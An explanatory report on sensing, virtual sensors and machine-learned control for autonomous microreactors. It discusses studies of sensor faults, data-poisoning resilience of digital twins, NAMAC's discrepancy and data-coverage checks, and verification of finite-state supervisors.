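Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect sensors in microreactors to face temperatures above 550°C, corrosive coolants and, in some designs, fast neutrons. The cores are too small for a dense set of instruments, and many designs will run longer than large plants between refuelling and maintenance, which leaves fewer chances to replace or recalibrate sensors. Ramuhalli and Cetiner therefore call for methods that calibrate sensors while the reactor runs. They also suggest building some sensors into the core structure during manufacture. This would save space, but a sensor inside a solid block would be hard to replace.

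In 2019, Ramuhalli and Cetiner could not say which measurements were essential for operating a microreactor autonomously and which would only be useful for studying the first unit. They planned to identify a minimum set later.

The heat-pipe reactor illustrates the difficulty. Where a pump pushes coolant through the core, engineers can calculate how much heat leaves it from three measurements:

Q = ṁ c (T_out − T_in)

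Here Q is the heat removed per second, ṁ is the coolant's mass flow rate, c is its specific heat capacity, and the two temperatures are measured at the outlet and inlet. A heat-pipe core removes heat through many separate pipes instead of a single coolant stream, and each pipe can fail on its own.

If one of a core's 600 heat pipes fails and its six neighbours take over its heat, each neighbour carries about 17 percent more than before. The total heat leaving the core does not change, so instruments that measure the reactor's output do not detect the failure. The core around the failed pipe becomes hotter and expands more than the material beside it, which strains the structure. If a neighbour fails under the extra load, the hot region grows. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect that a controller for such a reactor would need data on both pipe failures and thermal strain to determine whether the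 core is losing enough heat. Fitting a thermometer to each pipe would be difficult in a small, hot core, so the software would probably have to infer some failures from a few nearby measurements.

Some measurements might come from outside the reactor. *Low Contrast Absorber Localization in Heat Pipe Microreactors* (2026) studies a way to locate the absorbers in the twelve control drums of a modelled reactor based on public descriptions of Westinghouse's design. The method uses muons, particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere. Muons can pass through a whole reactor, and dense materials scatter them, so detectors outside can build up a picture of the inside. This could expose a false drum-position signal without another sensor in the core. However, only about one muon a minute crosses each square centimetre of ground, so the method would suit occasional checks better than real-time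 control.

### Virtual sensors

A virtual sensor calculates an estimate of a quantity that is not measured directly, using measurements of other quantities. According to *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026), the aim for ever smaller reactors is to reconstruct full maps of temperature, flow and pressure from a few sensors at the boundary, such as a flow meter at an inlet.

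The model of Almukhametov and colleagues, at Texas A&M University and Argonne National Laboratory, shows how this can work. They represent a test facility as a network of points joined by pipes and heat exchangers. Some points have thermometers and others do not. For a point without one, the software first makes a rough estimate from the neighbouring points that have them:

T̂ = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + ... + (terms for heater power and flow) + b

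The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to simulations. A neural network then refines the estimate as it calculates how heat moves through the facility over time. In simulated power changes that the network had not trained on, the average error at points without thermometers was 0.91 degrees for forecasts 60 seconds ahead and 2.18 degrees for forecasts 300 seconds ahead. The researchers fitted the first-estimate formula to all their simulations, apparently including the test cases, so the errors might be somewhat larger on new data. They also adapted the model to the real facility with only 30 sequences of experimental data, and the adapted model followed a steep change in power. The facility runs at roughly 30 to 130°C, far cooler than a microreactor core.

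The formula also shows how a virtual sensor passes on a fault. If a neighbouring thermometer has a weight of 0.6 and reads 10 degrees low, the first estimate will be 6 degrees low. The model marks whether each point has a measurement available, so it can work around a missing reading. But a drifting thermometer still produces a reading, so it stays marked as available and the model uses the false value. A faulty flow meter could cause errors at more points, because the model uses one flow rate to calculate how heat moves along a whole loop. Almukhametov and colleagues say their method could be extended to handle corrupted readings.

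Faults can also give a learned virtual sensor inputs outside the conditions it trained on. *Spatiotemporal Reconstruction of Global Radiation from Sparse Sensor Sequences* (2025) includes a model of the flow inside a microreactor heat exchanger, whose channels are too narrow for instruments. Its data come from 1,546 simulations in which the inlet temperature, inlet speed and heat input stay within 10 percent of their normal values, which for temperature is about 29 degrees either side of normal. If an inlet thermometer drifted by 40 degrees while the exchanger was running normally, the model would receive a temperature outside that range.

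### Has a nuclear plant used one?

In 2019, Ramuhalli and Cetiner knew of no virtual sensor in use at a nuclear power plant. Whether that was right depends on what counts as one. Large plants have a method called data validation and reconciliation, which combines measurements from many instruments with the laws of physics to estimate how much heat the core produces. It gives more weight to the more certain measurements. For two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, the combined value is

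x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

For example, suppose a meter measures a water flow of 1,000 kilograms per second, give or take 20, and a calculation from other instruments gives 970, give or take 10. The combined estimate is 976, give or take about 9, which is more certain than either alone. But if the meter has an unsuspected fault, the formula still pulls the estimate towards the faulty reading.

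After a review in 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted this method for determining a reactor's thermal power, under set conditions. The NRC's presentation *Data Validation and Reconciliation* describes it as an application of digital twins. Westinghouse (2025), which sells the method, says that plants have used it to analyse thermal performance for over 30 years, and that the smaller uncertainty can allow a plant to raise its output by 1 to 1.5 percent. So, on a broad definition, nuclear plants were using virtual sensors well before 2019. But this version relies on hundreds of instruments, whereas a microreactor would need virtual sensors because it has so few instruments.

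Machine-learned versions are newer, and the known examples are used for narrower tasks. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2023) presents virtual neutron monitors that would stand in for a real one while operators bypass or calibrate it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company Blue Wave used machine learning to check sensors inside reactors owned by the utility Constellation. In 2023 it identified several suspect sensors at Limerick 2, in Pennsylvania, and the plant took them offline. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a twin that estimates the state of Purdue University's research reactor in real time, detects anomalies and makes forecasts. None of these is a learned virtual sensor used to control a power reactor.

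### How well do learned estimates survive bad sensors?

The broadest test comes from outside the nuclear field. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of learned model on nine datasets, including ones from a simulated chemical plant, batteries and racing cars. They corrupted one sensor at a time in ten ways, such as a constant offset, random noise, gradual drift, occasional spikes and a reading stuck at one value. They raised the severity in 20 steps, up to an offset of three times the sensor's normal spread.

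In at least one setting, each model did worse than a trivial method that ignores the sensors and always predicts the average of the training data. Models built from many small decision trees held up well. Training one type of neural network with missing or corrupted data made it about as robust as the best models, but less accurate when all the sensors were healthy. The test included only one faulty sensor at a time, but heat and radiation in a microreactor could degrade several together.

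One response is to identify the bad sensor and stop using it. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes a diagnostic program for autonomous reactors that picks out the sensors behind an abnormal pattern without needing the possible faults defined beforehand. A controller would still have to determine whether those sensors are faulty or correctly recording a fault in the reactor. In a heat-pipe core, a single high temperature reading could mean a bad sensor or a failed pipe. The wrong conclusion could lead to an unnecessary shutdown or an overheated core.

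Another response is to check the learned model against physics. *GURU* (2026) sets out a plan for a digital twin of a microreactor small enough for a helicopter to carry. Learned models would quickly rank the options, and the final decision would be based on validated physics calculations. So far the project has a working prototype of the anomaly detector. Physics calculations can rule out an impossible combination of readings, such as a core that cools while its power rises and its heat removal stays the same. They are less useful against plausible errors, because a correct calculation that starts from a wrong temperature also gives a wrong answer.

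Researchers are also testing whether software can recognise deliberately falsified readings. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), at Argonne, compared four machine-learning approaches using data from the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, a facility that circulates liquid sodium. They added simulated attacks to real operating records from 214 sensors and set points, out of 11,899 available data points (*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, 2025).

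### The Georgia Tech and Idaho study

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) measured how false data affect the machine-learned parts of a reactor controller. Idaho National Laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology used a testbed consisting of a reactor simulator, an industrial control computer of the kind plants use, the autonomous control system, a database of training data, and a computer that acted as the attacker. They simulated a large pressurised-water plant because they found no sufficiently detailed simulator of an advanced reactor's controls. A related thesis, *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023), added a second, less detailed simulator, also of a pressurised-water reactor.

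The control system contained several learned digital twins. One monitored 70 plant variables for malfunctions, another classified a steam generator as steady or changing, and a third forecast the steam generator's behaviour. The training data covered a simple routine near the start of the fuel's life. The reactor ran at full power for 30 minutes, at 70 percent for 15 and at full power again for 15, and repeated this seven times. The researchers built two versions of each twin, one tuned by hand and the other by software.

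Spirito and Lamb considered false training data, false live data, and changes to the models. In the first case, they altered one steam-generator variable in the training data to resemble a sensor stuck at a high value, then retrained the twins. The table shows the forecaster's average error (reported without units) before and after this change.

| Forecaster | Reactor power | Error before | Error after | Increase |
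|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Changing | 0.199 | 5.017 | 25 times |
| Tuned automatically | Steady | 0.017 | 3.248 | 196 times |
| Tuned automatically | Changing | 0.014 | 7.177 | 520 times |

The automatically tuned forecaster was more than ten times as accurate as the other when trained on healthy data. After training on false data, it was the worse of the two when power was changing, and it overestimated the flow by 210 kilograms per second. Its accuracy in normal tests therefore did not predict how it would behave after training on bad data. A real stuck sensor could have a similar effect if its readings entered the data used to update the forecaster.

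The twin that looked for malfunctions was hardly affected, so it would have raised no alarm about the forecasts. Spirito and Lamb explain that if the forecast flow is too low, the controller may add too much water and overfill the steam generator, and if it is too high, the controller may add too little and let the generator run dry. Either error could end in a scram. They expect safety systems and the second steam generator to prevent serious damage, and think the most plausible outcome is a shutdown that the operators and the plant's security team then investigate. An unattended microreactor would have no such team on site.

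The researchers measured the forecast errors but inferred these consequences. Their design included another learned twin to choose control actions, but they left it out of the testbed because they thought the actions could be worked out from the other twins' outputs. The experiment therefore shows that false data can ruin a forecast, but not how a complete controller would act on that forecast or how the reactor would respond.

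Spirito and Lamb report that a false valve position in the live data could cause a reactor trip (a scram) while the plant was running steadily. They rated each threat low, medium or high for likelihood and impact, and ranked false live data first, false training data second and changes to the models third. The ranking rests on judgement, and one part is hard to reconcile with the measurements. They rated false training data as a high risk only for the hand-tuned system, although the errors grew far more in the automatically tuned one. They reason that the automatically tuned system would trigger a scram before any serious damage.

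The journal article on the study, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, concludes that the two versions were similarly resilient, "proving that neither is inherently more secure". A few tests on one simulated plant cannot prove that in general, but the recommended defences do not depend on it. Spirito and Lamb advise developers to check training data before every update, compare live readings with expected patterns, and keep copies of the models and their training data offline. Those copies would also let engineers recover from an accidental sensor fault by going back to a version trained before the fault began.

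## What happens when the plant enters a state the controller was not trained on?

A bad sensor can give a learned model unfamiliar data while the reactor runs normally. Equipment can also fail in a way that nobody simulated and put the reactor in a state outside the model's training data, even though every sensor works.

Ramuhalli and Cetiner expected that the automation would have to handle some of these cases. They noted in 2019 that a microreactor can have more possible states to plan for than a conventional plant. For economic reasons, developers might therefore plan responses only for the most likely scenarios and leave unlikely events, including some with severe consequences, to the autonomous system.

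States outside the training data are a problem for a learned controller. Data from ordinary operation contain few rare events, so the controller would be least prepared for the situations in which the plant relied on it most. Developers can simulate rare accidents as often as they like, but they can't simulate accidents they haven't thought of.

A model can be accurate within its training data and badly wrong outside it, as a small calculation shows. In a sodium-cooled reactor that produces 60 megawatts of heat with a flow of 470 kilograms per second, the sodium warms by about 99°C as it passes through the core. Halving the flow at the same power doubles that rise. Suppose a model has fitted a straight line to data only from flows between 80 and 100 percent of normal.

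| Flow | Actual temperature rise | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99°C | 99°C |
| 80% | 123°C | 123°C |
| 50% | 197°C | 160°C |
| 25% | 395°C | 191°C |

Between 80 and 100 percent of normal flow, the model's error is at most 1.5 degrees, so it would pass tests that used similar data. At a quarter of normal flow, its estimate is 204 degrees too low. In a real reactor, feedback would reduce the power, so the temperature would rise less. A neural network can also fit a curve instead of a line, but nothing constrains the curve to follow the physics beyond the training data.

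### How NAMAC works

North Carolina State University, Idaho National Laboratory and Zachry Nuclear Engineering built a safeguard against this kind of error into the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC). In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) describe NAMAC as a system that recommends actions to operators. They do not necessarily want it to replace ordinary control, but they mention that as an option for microreactors operating remotely.

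They tested it on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that ran in Idaho until 1994. Two pumps push sodium through the core. In the simulated accident one pump weakens, and NAMAC has to decide when to speed up the other and by how much. It has five parts:

- The **diagnosis twin** estimates quantities that no sensor measures, above all the temperature at the centre of the hottest fuel.
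- The **strategy inventory** lists the actions available in the present state.
- The **prognosis twin** forecasts what the reactor would do after each action.
- The **strategy assessment** scores the forecasts and recommends the action with the highest score.
- The **discrepancy checker** compares the forecast for the chosen action with what the reactor then does. If they differ too much, it calls for a scram.

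Lin and colleagues write that a large discrepancy could mean either that the twins are working outside their training data or that they were never accurate enough. The checker does not have to determine which, because NAMAC's advice is unreliable in both cases. But the checker does need a forecast, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning may choose actions without producing one. Its developers would then have to add a separate model for the comparison.

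The first version of NAMAC was trained on a single type of accident, in which a pump lost half its speed in 50 seconds. *On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins* (Lin, Dinh and Bao, 2020) reports that its recommendations were reasonable for similar accidents, but for others they were either too cautious or could have led to component failure. Yet each digital twin had a relative error below 5 percent when tested separately on data that included unfamiliar cases, so those tests would have missed the bad recommendations.

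In their 2021 review of software risk in these twins, Lin and colleagues divide the assessment into uncertainty analysis of each twin and software risk analysis of the system the twins form together. The system-level analysis matters because a modest error in one twin becomes an input to the next.

### Better networks, with new weaknesses

Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, increased the number of simulated accidents from 2,000 to about 12,000 and replaced the twins' simple networks with recurrent ones. To compare the two kinds of diagnosis twin, they trained both on accidents with a 50 percent pump fault and tested them on milder and more severe ones. The table gives the mean squared errors.

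| Pump fault | Simple network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (training) | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| 25% | 18.96 | 4.93 |
| 75% | 23.33 | 1.41 |

The recurrent network performed much better on unfamiliar faults. But when the researchers added random noise of 0.1 percent, less than half a degree, to the temperature of the sodium leaving the core, its error on the training accidents rose from 1.94 to 192.76, while the simple network's rose only from 2.57 to 3.10. Lin and colleagues still chose the recurrent network. It was less sensitive to noise in the other two temperatures, and in separate tests with four inputs it had stayed accurate despite set amounts of drift and noise.

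Tuning the prognosis twin involved a similar trade-off, and as with Spirito and Lamb's forecasters, accuracy under familiar conditions was a poor guide to performance elsewhere. An automatic search for the best network settings reduced the error in forecast fuel temperature from 1.70 to 1.18 degrees on the set of accidents that had supplied the training data, but raised it from 4.43 to 6.95 degrees on a set with different timing and pump responses.

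### The 2021 experiment

In the main demonstration, one pump began to lose torque, the turning force from its motor, after 10 seconds. At 20 seconds, the researchers paused the simulation and queried NAMAC for a recommendation.

The diagnosis twin estimated the fuel temperature. The strategy inventory started from 300 combinations of a final torque for the healthy pump and a time to begin raising it, and found 245 of them available. The prognosis twin forecast how the reactor would respond to each one over a run of 250 seconds. The strategy assessment then gave points for every second of each forecast:

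| Quantity | 5 points | 1 point | −10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak fuel temperature | 600 to 615°C | 615 to 685°C | Above 685°C |
| Change in core power | Up to 10% | 10 to 20% | Over 20% |
| Change in the healthy pump's torque | Up to 25% | 25 to 50% | Over 50% |

The winning strategy raised the healthy pump's torque by about 12 percent, starting at 68 seconds. The prognosis twin forecast a peak fuel temperature of 608.7°C, 76 degrees below the 685°C operating limit, and core power within 2 percent of normal.

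The simulation resumed, and the discrepancy checker compared forecast and outcome at 100 and 200 seconds. Its formula is

ζ = ε / x₀

where x₀ is the normal value of a quantity and ε is the root-mean-square error of the forecast. To get ε, the software squares the difference between forecast and outcome at each moment, averages the squares and takes the square root. The reactor's normal power is 60 megawatts, and at the first check the error was 0.36 megawatts:

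ζ = 0.36 / 60 = 0.006, or 0.60 percent

At the second check, the error was 0.54 megawatts, or about 0.9 percent. The discrepancies in fuel temperature were 0.48 and 0.43 percent. Lin and colleagues had set the limit at 10 percent for both quantities, so the reactor kept running.

Further tests covered 46 pump faults, varying how much torque the pump lost and how fast. In 43 cases, both discrepancies stayed below 10 percent. In the other three, one of them exceeded the limit, which would trigger a scram. In all three, the pump lost all its torque at a rate of 10 percent per second.

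The checker flagged the most violent faults, where the forecasts were worst, which is encouraging. But all 46 were versions of one accident, so the experiment tested how NAMAC handles a bigger or faster pump fault than usual. It did not include a different kind of event, such as a sodium leak or a control rod that moves by itself.

By the researchers' own criteria, 96 percent of the forecasts were accurate enough on average, but only 67 percent of the scores based on them were, mainly because the scoring bands have sharp edges. If the forecast change in power is 9.9 percent and the actual change is 10.1 percent, the forecast is nearly perfect, but the strategy earns 1 point per second instead of the expected 5. When Lin and colleagues widened the power bands to 15 and 30 percent, the average error in the power score fell from 1.07 to 0.004. The discrepancy checker would not detect these scoring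 errors because it checks only the forecasts.

### Errors the checker could miss

The normal fuel temperature in the simulation is 606°C, so a 10 percent limit on the discrepancy allows an error of about 61 degrees. If NAMAC recommends an action with a forecast fuel temperature of 640°C and the fuel settles at 695°C, the discrepancy is 55 degrees, or 9 percent. The checker lets the reactor continue although the fuel is 10 degrees over its temperature limit of 685°C.

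Averaging the error over time can hide a short peak. If the forecast is 150 degrees too low for 10 seconds and exact for the other 90, the root-mean-square error over the 100 seconds is 47 degrees, or 7.8 percent. In the demonstration, the first check also came 80 seconds after NAMAC issued its recommendation.

The checker's test of fuel temperature is less independent than its test of core power. For core power, it compares the forecast with a sensor reading. No sensor measures fuel temperature, so the checker compares the outputs of the prognosis and diagnosis twins, which both learned from the same simulator. If both twins underestimate the fuel temperature by 40 degrees in an unfamiliar state, the checker finds no discrepancy. This resembles the common cause failures that RESHA is used to find.

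Another weakness is that the scoring rule penalises a temperature above 685°C but does not forbid it. Suppose two strategies have the same pump score. The first keeps the fuel at 680°C throughout but changes the power by 15 percent. It earns 1 point per second for temperature and 1 for power, or 500 points in 250 seconds. The second holds the power within 10 percent but lets the fuel exceed 685°C for one minute. It earns 1,250 points for power and loses 410 for temperature, for a total of 840. The second strategy therefore scores higher, and the checker does not flag it if the reactor behaves as forecast.

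Lin and colleagues made up the point values for the demonstration and say that users can change the weights. Before scoring, a developer could also remove any strategy whose forecast exceeds the limit.

Most of these errors are in information rather than in commands to the pumps. *Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface* criticizes STPA and HAZCADS in general for concentrating on control actions and giving less attention to the feedback behind them. An analysis of NAMAC that examined only the command "raise the pump torque" could miss a case where two digital twins agree on a wrong temperature.

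### How realistic was the test?

Lin and colleagues used the same simulator, GOTHIC, to generate the training data and to stand in for the reactor, so that the two would be consistent. NAMAC therefore never had to handle the differences between a simulation and a real plant, because any errors in GOTHIC's physics were present in both. In a real EBR-II, even a type of accident covered in training might have produced readings unlike those the twins were trained on.

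The pause at 20 seconds also gave NAMAC unlimited time to work. A real pump losing 10 percent of its torque per second would stop during a ten-second calculation, so the advice would arrive too late, after the plant's state had changed.

The experiment also simplified the fault. To forecast the flow, the strategy inventory needs the failing pump's final torque and the time when the decline will stop. The diagnosis twin should eventually determine these values, but in the experiment the researchers supplied them. In one example, NAMAC gives advice at 37.8 seconds, while the pump is still slowing down, assuming the pump will settle at 78 percent of its normal torque at 70 seconds. If the pump instead failed completely, NAMAC would have chosen its response for a much milder accident. Supplying the end state removes much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar event, because an operator facing a new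 fault would not know it either.

The experiment also provides little evidence about advice close to the temperature limit. In the accidents that Lin and colleagues used for training, the pump faults ranged up to a 98 percent loss, but the hottest fuel reached only about 650°C because the reactor's own feedback reduced the power as the temperature rose. Fuel temperatures above 685°C, where a wrong estimate would do the most harm, would therefore have been outside the training data.

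### Recognising an unfamiliar state in advance

The discrepancy checker reacts only after the reactor has departed from the forecast. Wang, Dinh and Lin (2023), in *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins*, looked for an earlier warning by assessing whether the present state lies within the range that a digital twin has learned, a property called data coverage.

Wang and colleagues decided against checking only whether each reading lies within the range of the training data, because the readings depend on one another. Full power is ordinary, and so is a stopped pump during an accident, but the digital twin's training data may not include the two together.

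Their best method trains ten networks on the same data from different random starting points. Where there are plenty of data, the networks learn nearly the same answer. Elsewhere nothing holds them together and their answers spread out. The software measures the spread as a standard deviation:

σ = √( (μ₁² + μ₂² + ... + μ_M²)/M − μ̄² )

Here M is the number of networks, μ₁ to μ_M are their estimates, and μ̄ is the average estimate. As an invented example, suppose three networks estimate the fuel temperature at 611, 612 and 613°C. The spread is 0.8 degrees. In a second state they estimate 640, 670 and 700°C, and the spread is 24.5 degrees. With a threshold of 5 degrees, the software would treat the first state as covered and the second as uncovered.

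To score the method, the researchers counted a state as covered if the twin's estimate was close enough to the simulator's value, and as uncovered otherwise. The experiment therefore measures how well the method finds wrong estimates. A completely new state counts as covered if the twin's estimate is right by luck.

With simple networks and two other ways of measuring the spread, the method caught 98 percent of the uncovered states. It wrongly flagged about 2 percent of covered states with one measure and about 5 percent with the other. The harder test used recurrent networks, which were trained on 54 simulated accidents and tested on 11,578 moments from 14 others. The results depended heavily on the thresholds Wang and colleagues set for acceptable error in the twin and for the spread that would trigger an alarm.

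| How they set the thresholds | Uncovered states caught | Uncovered states missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the training results | 88% | 978 of 8,129 | 13% |
| Accepted error tuned to 1.5°C | 100% | 0 of 5,805 | 31% |
| Accepted error and alarm threshold both tuned | Over 99.9% | 3 of 5,805 | 1.5% |

The number of uncovered states changes between rows because the accepted error defines them.

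The researchers tuned the thresholds in the last row on the same 14 accidents that they used to test the method, so the excellent result shows what the method can do when someone already knows the answers. The first row is closer to what a developer would get on a new kind of accident. The best alarm threshold was also far above any spread seen in training, and Wang and colleagues advise caution in choosing such a value. Neighbouring moments in one accident are much alike, so the large number of moments is less reassuring than it seems.

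In choosing the alarm threshold, they counted a missed state as three times as bad as a false alarm:

cost = 3 × missed states + 1 × false alarms

Tuning reduced this measure from 3,393 to 95. The factor of three is a judgement, and the right value depends on what happens after an alarm.

### Scram when the state is uncovered

In NAMAC's later design, an alarm shuts the reactor down. *Trustworthiness modeling and evaluation for a nearly autonomous management and control system* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2024) describes a discrepancy checker that includes the coverage test. If the diagnosis twin does not cover the reactor's state at the time of a check, the software assumes the discrepancy is over the limit and issues a scram command. This partly solves the problem of two twins agreeing on a wrong temperature, because the checker no longer accepts their agreement in an uncovered state.

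The new checker also compares values at a single moment instead of averaging them over time. Averaging can no longer hide a brief peak, but the checker will miss any peak that falls between two checks.

Coverage also matters earlier, when NAMAC prepares its advice. NAMAC is meant to keep a collection of diagnosis twins and choose one that covers the plant's present state. Wang and colleagues assume that the collection always contains a suitable twin. This assumption is reasonable for a pump fault of an unusual size but doubtful for an event that nobody foresaw, since no one would have trained a twin for it.

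The 2024 paper also estimates how far people should trust NAMAC's recommendations. For a system in operation, it multiplies the confidence in six assumptions:

0.9 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 ≈ 0.79

The two values of 0.9 are the confidence that the discrepancy limits for power and fuel temperature are right. The first 1 means that sensors measure power correctly when they work. The last three values come from test results and give the confidence in the diagnosis twin's estimates when the coverage test has accepted them. With these values, the modeled confidence that the recommendation is correct is 79 percent even when every check gives a good result. Wang and colleagues note that the true figure may be higher.

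Almost all of the missing 21 percent comes from the two values of 0.9, which are the researchers' judgement. If the discrepancy limits were certain to be right, the result would be 98 percent. The calculation also assumes that NAMAC can detect a failed sensor, although the system did not yet have that function.

Wang and colleagues graded the evidence as high, medium or low, and counted these grades as 100, 70 and 20 percent. They scored NAMAC's development process at 70 percent. Averaging the grades within each part gives the following scores for the twins.

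| Part of the twins' development | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated training data | 40% | 45% |
| Training of the networks | 30% | 85% |
| Testing of the twins and the whole system | 20% | 20% |
| Choice of requirements | 10% | 100% (assumed) |

The weighted average is 57.5 percent. The published total is higher because the researchers also assumed that NAMAC's overall structure is fully adequate, and this assumption appears to account for about 30 percent of the final weight. More than half of the 70 points therefore come from untested assumptions.

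The low grades are more informative than the total because they bear directly on whether NAMAC would recognise an unfamiliar state in a real reactor. They went to the validation of the simulator, the uncertainty of the simulator and of the twins, and the testing of the whole system for risk. The validation grade was low partly because nobody had compared the simulator's peak fuel temperatures with measurements.

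### When is a scram a sound answer?

A scram is attractive because the software does not have to diagnose the problem first. EBR-II's human operators relied on the same idea. Under the emergency procedure that Lin and colleagues used for their scenarios, operators who found abnormal flow first tried to restore normal conditions. If that failed, they scrammed the reactor and switched off the main pumps.

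A scram is a sound fallback only if it leaves the reactor safer in every state where the software might give up control. That depends mainly on whether the core can lose its decay heat passively. The scram must also work independently of the controller, and the alarm must come before any damage. The coverage test helps with the timing because it can raise an alarm before the reactor departs from the forecast.

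It also matters whether the alarm goes to the plant or to an operator. In the 2021 simulation, the checker sent the scram command straight to the plant, but Lin and colleagues also describe it as a signal to the operator. Relying on an operator may delay the scram by a few seconds at a staffed plant, but the delay could be much longer at an unattended one.

Stopping the chain reaction can also create a hazard if the rest of the plant keeps running, as with the overcooling in MARVEL. The safe response to an unfamiliar state in MARVEL is to scram the reactor and stop the engines. A developer would have to work out such a sequence in advance for each design and make it simple enough to run without a learned model.

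A needless scram costs more at a remote site than at a staffed one, because someone has to travel there to restart the reactor. If the trip and restart take two days, a reactor that produces 2 megawatts of electricity loses 96 megawatt-hours, and ten false alarms a year would reduce its annual output by about 5.5 percent. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect that microreactors will need to run at full output for most of the year to compete with diesel generators. The owner would also need backup power during each outage, and an outage could endanger an Arctic town that depends on the reactor for heat.

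Even a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent could be too high. If software with that rate checked the reactor once an hour, it would cause a false scram about every 67 hours. Wang and colleagues measured the rate during simulated accidents, where conditions change quickly, so it should be lower in normal operation. They did not report a rate for months of routine operation, and a developer would need one before letting the coverage test shut down a remote reactor.

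Frequent false scrams would put pressure on the owner to raise the alarm threshold, and more states outside the training data would then go undetected. A better remedy is to train the digital twins on a wider range of ordinary conditions, so that fewer harmless states trigger the alarm.

A developer could also add a step between continuing to operate and shutting down. When the state first looked unfamiliar, a simple hand-written controller could take over and lower the power, and the reactor would scram only if the state stayed unfamiliar for a set time. Ramuhalli and Cetiner mention automatic power reductions as one way to manage a reactor within a single operating mode. NAMAC's checker has no such step and either lets the reactor continue or calls for a scram. Lowering the power would prevent some needless visits to the site, but it would also keep the reactor running in a state its software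 was not trained on. This step would be reasonable only where the reactor protection system can still catch the faults that the twins have missed.

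## What can be shown about a controller before it runs a reactor?

A hand-written controller that only lowers the power can take few actions, and engineers can check all of them before they install it. They can't check a neural network that way, because its inputs can take an endless range of values. They can instead test it in simulation or estimate how often its output will be right. US laboratories and universities have tried proof, simulation and reliability estimates, and each supports a different kind of claim about a controller.

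### Oak Ridge's start-up supervisor

Oak Ridge planned three layers of control for the Transformational Challenge Reactor. In the bottom layer, ordinary feedback loops would hold temperatures and flows at their targets. The middle layer would determine when to change operating mode. Oak Ridge reserved the top layer for more advanced planning software, which it had not yet chosen.

For the middle layer, Cetiner and Ramuhalli chose a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one state from a fixed list and moves to another only when a listed event occurs. They thought software that searches through possible plans would assess a situation more realistically, but considered it too risky for the project's tight schedule. Finite-state machines had already been used in robots and self-driving cars.

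Ramuhalli and Cetiner define such a machine by five parts:

G = (X, E, f, x₀, Xₘ)

X is the set of states and E is the set of events. The rule f gives the next state for each state and event, x₀ is the starting state, and Xₘ is the set of "marked" states, in which the task counts as finished.

Their planned model has three groups of control rods. The software selects one group and commands it to STOP, INSERT or WITHDRAW. The movement of the rods could have these five parts:

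- X = {stopped, inserting, withdrawing}
- E = {STOP, INSERT, WITHDRAW}
- f includes the rule that WITHDRAW changes "stopped" to "withdrawing"
- x₀ = stopped
- Xₘ = {stopped}

A second machine, also with three states, records which group the software has selected. Combining the two gives 3 × 3 = 9 states, such as "group 2 selected and withdrawing". From each state, the software can select either of the other two groups or give either of the other two movement commands, which makes 36 possible moves. If a designer forbids changing groups while rods are moving, each of the six moving states loses two moves, leaving 24 in total, few enough to check by hand.

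Oak Ridge wanted to prove that the finished supervisor was non-blocking and controllable. A supervisor is non-blocking if it can reach a marked state from every state it can enter. Otherwise, it could get stuck in one state or in a loop of a few states. A supervisor is controllable if, at every point, it has a move for each event that the modelled plant could produce and the supervisor cannot prevent, such as a pump failing.

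### Checking a start-up procedure

A hypothetical procedure withdraws the three groups in order until the reactor is critical. To keep the table short, it combines stopping one group, selecting the next and withdrawing it into a single step.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| All rods in | Start command | Group 1 withdrawing |
| Group 1 withdrawing | Group 1 fully out | Group 2 withdrawing |
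| Group 2 withdrawing | Group 2 fully out | Group 3 withdrawing |
| Group 3 withdrawing | Reactor critical | Critical, rods stopped (marked) |

The procedure is non-blocking, because every row leads towards the marked state, but it is not controllable. The table has no move for the reactor becoming critical while group 1 or 2 is moving, which could happen if the fuel is more reactive than expected. It also has no move for the reactor remaining below critical once group 3 is fully out. The designer can fix both faults by adding moves that insert all the rods and end in a second marked state, "start-up abandoned".

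If group 2 jams halfway out, the real supervisor would wait for a "fully out" signal that never comes. The corrected procedure still passes both checks, because the model contains a path from "group 2 withdrawing" to a marked state. If the designer adds a "group 2 jammed" state with no exit, the non-blocking check detects the dead end.

A computer could easily check a much larger model than the nine-state one. If the model also recorded whether each group was in, partway or out, it would have up to 243 states, and recording whether each was jammed or free would raise that to 1,944. But the check would cover jams only if someone had thought to include them in the model.

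A false signal is harder to handle. If a faulty switch indicates that group 1 is fully out when it is only halfway, the supervisor starts moving group 2. Every move follows the proven rules, but the supervisor is in the wrong state. Cetiner and Ramuhalli name limited sensing as the main reason the same command can have different outcomes in a physical plant.

The basic model also does not include how long each step takes, so it cannot show the kind of overshoot that a late reading caused in the drum example. Cetiner and Ramuhalli describe timed versions that can show how soon an undesirable state could follow, but these need accurate data on those times.

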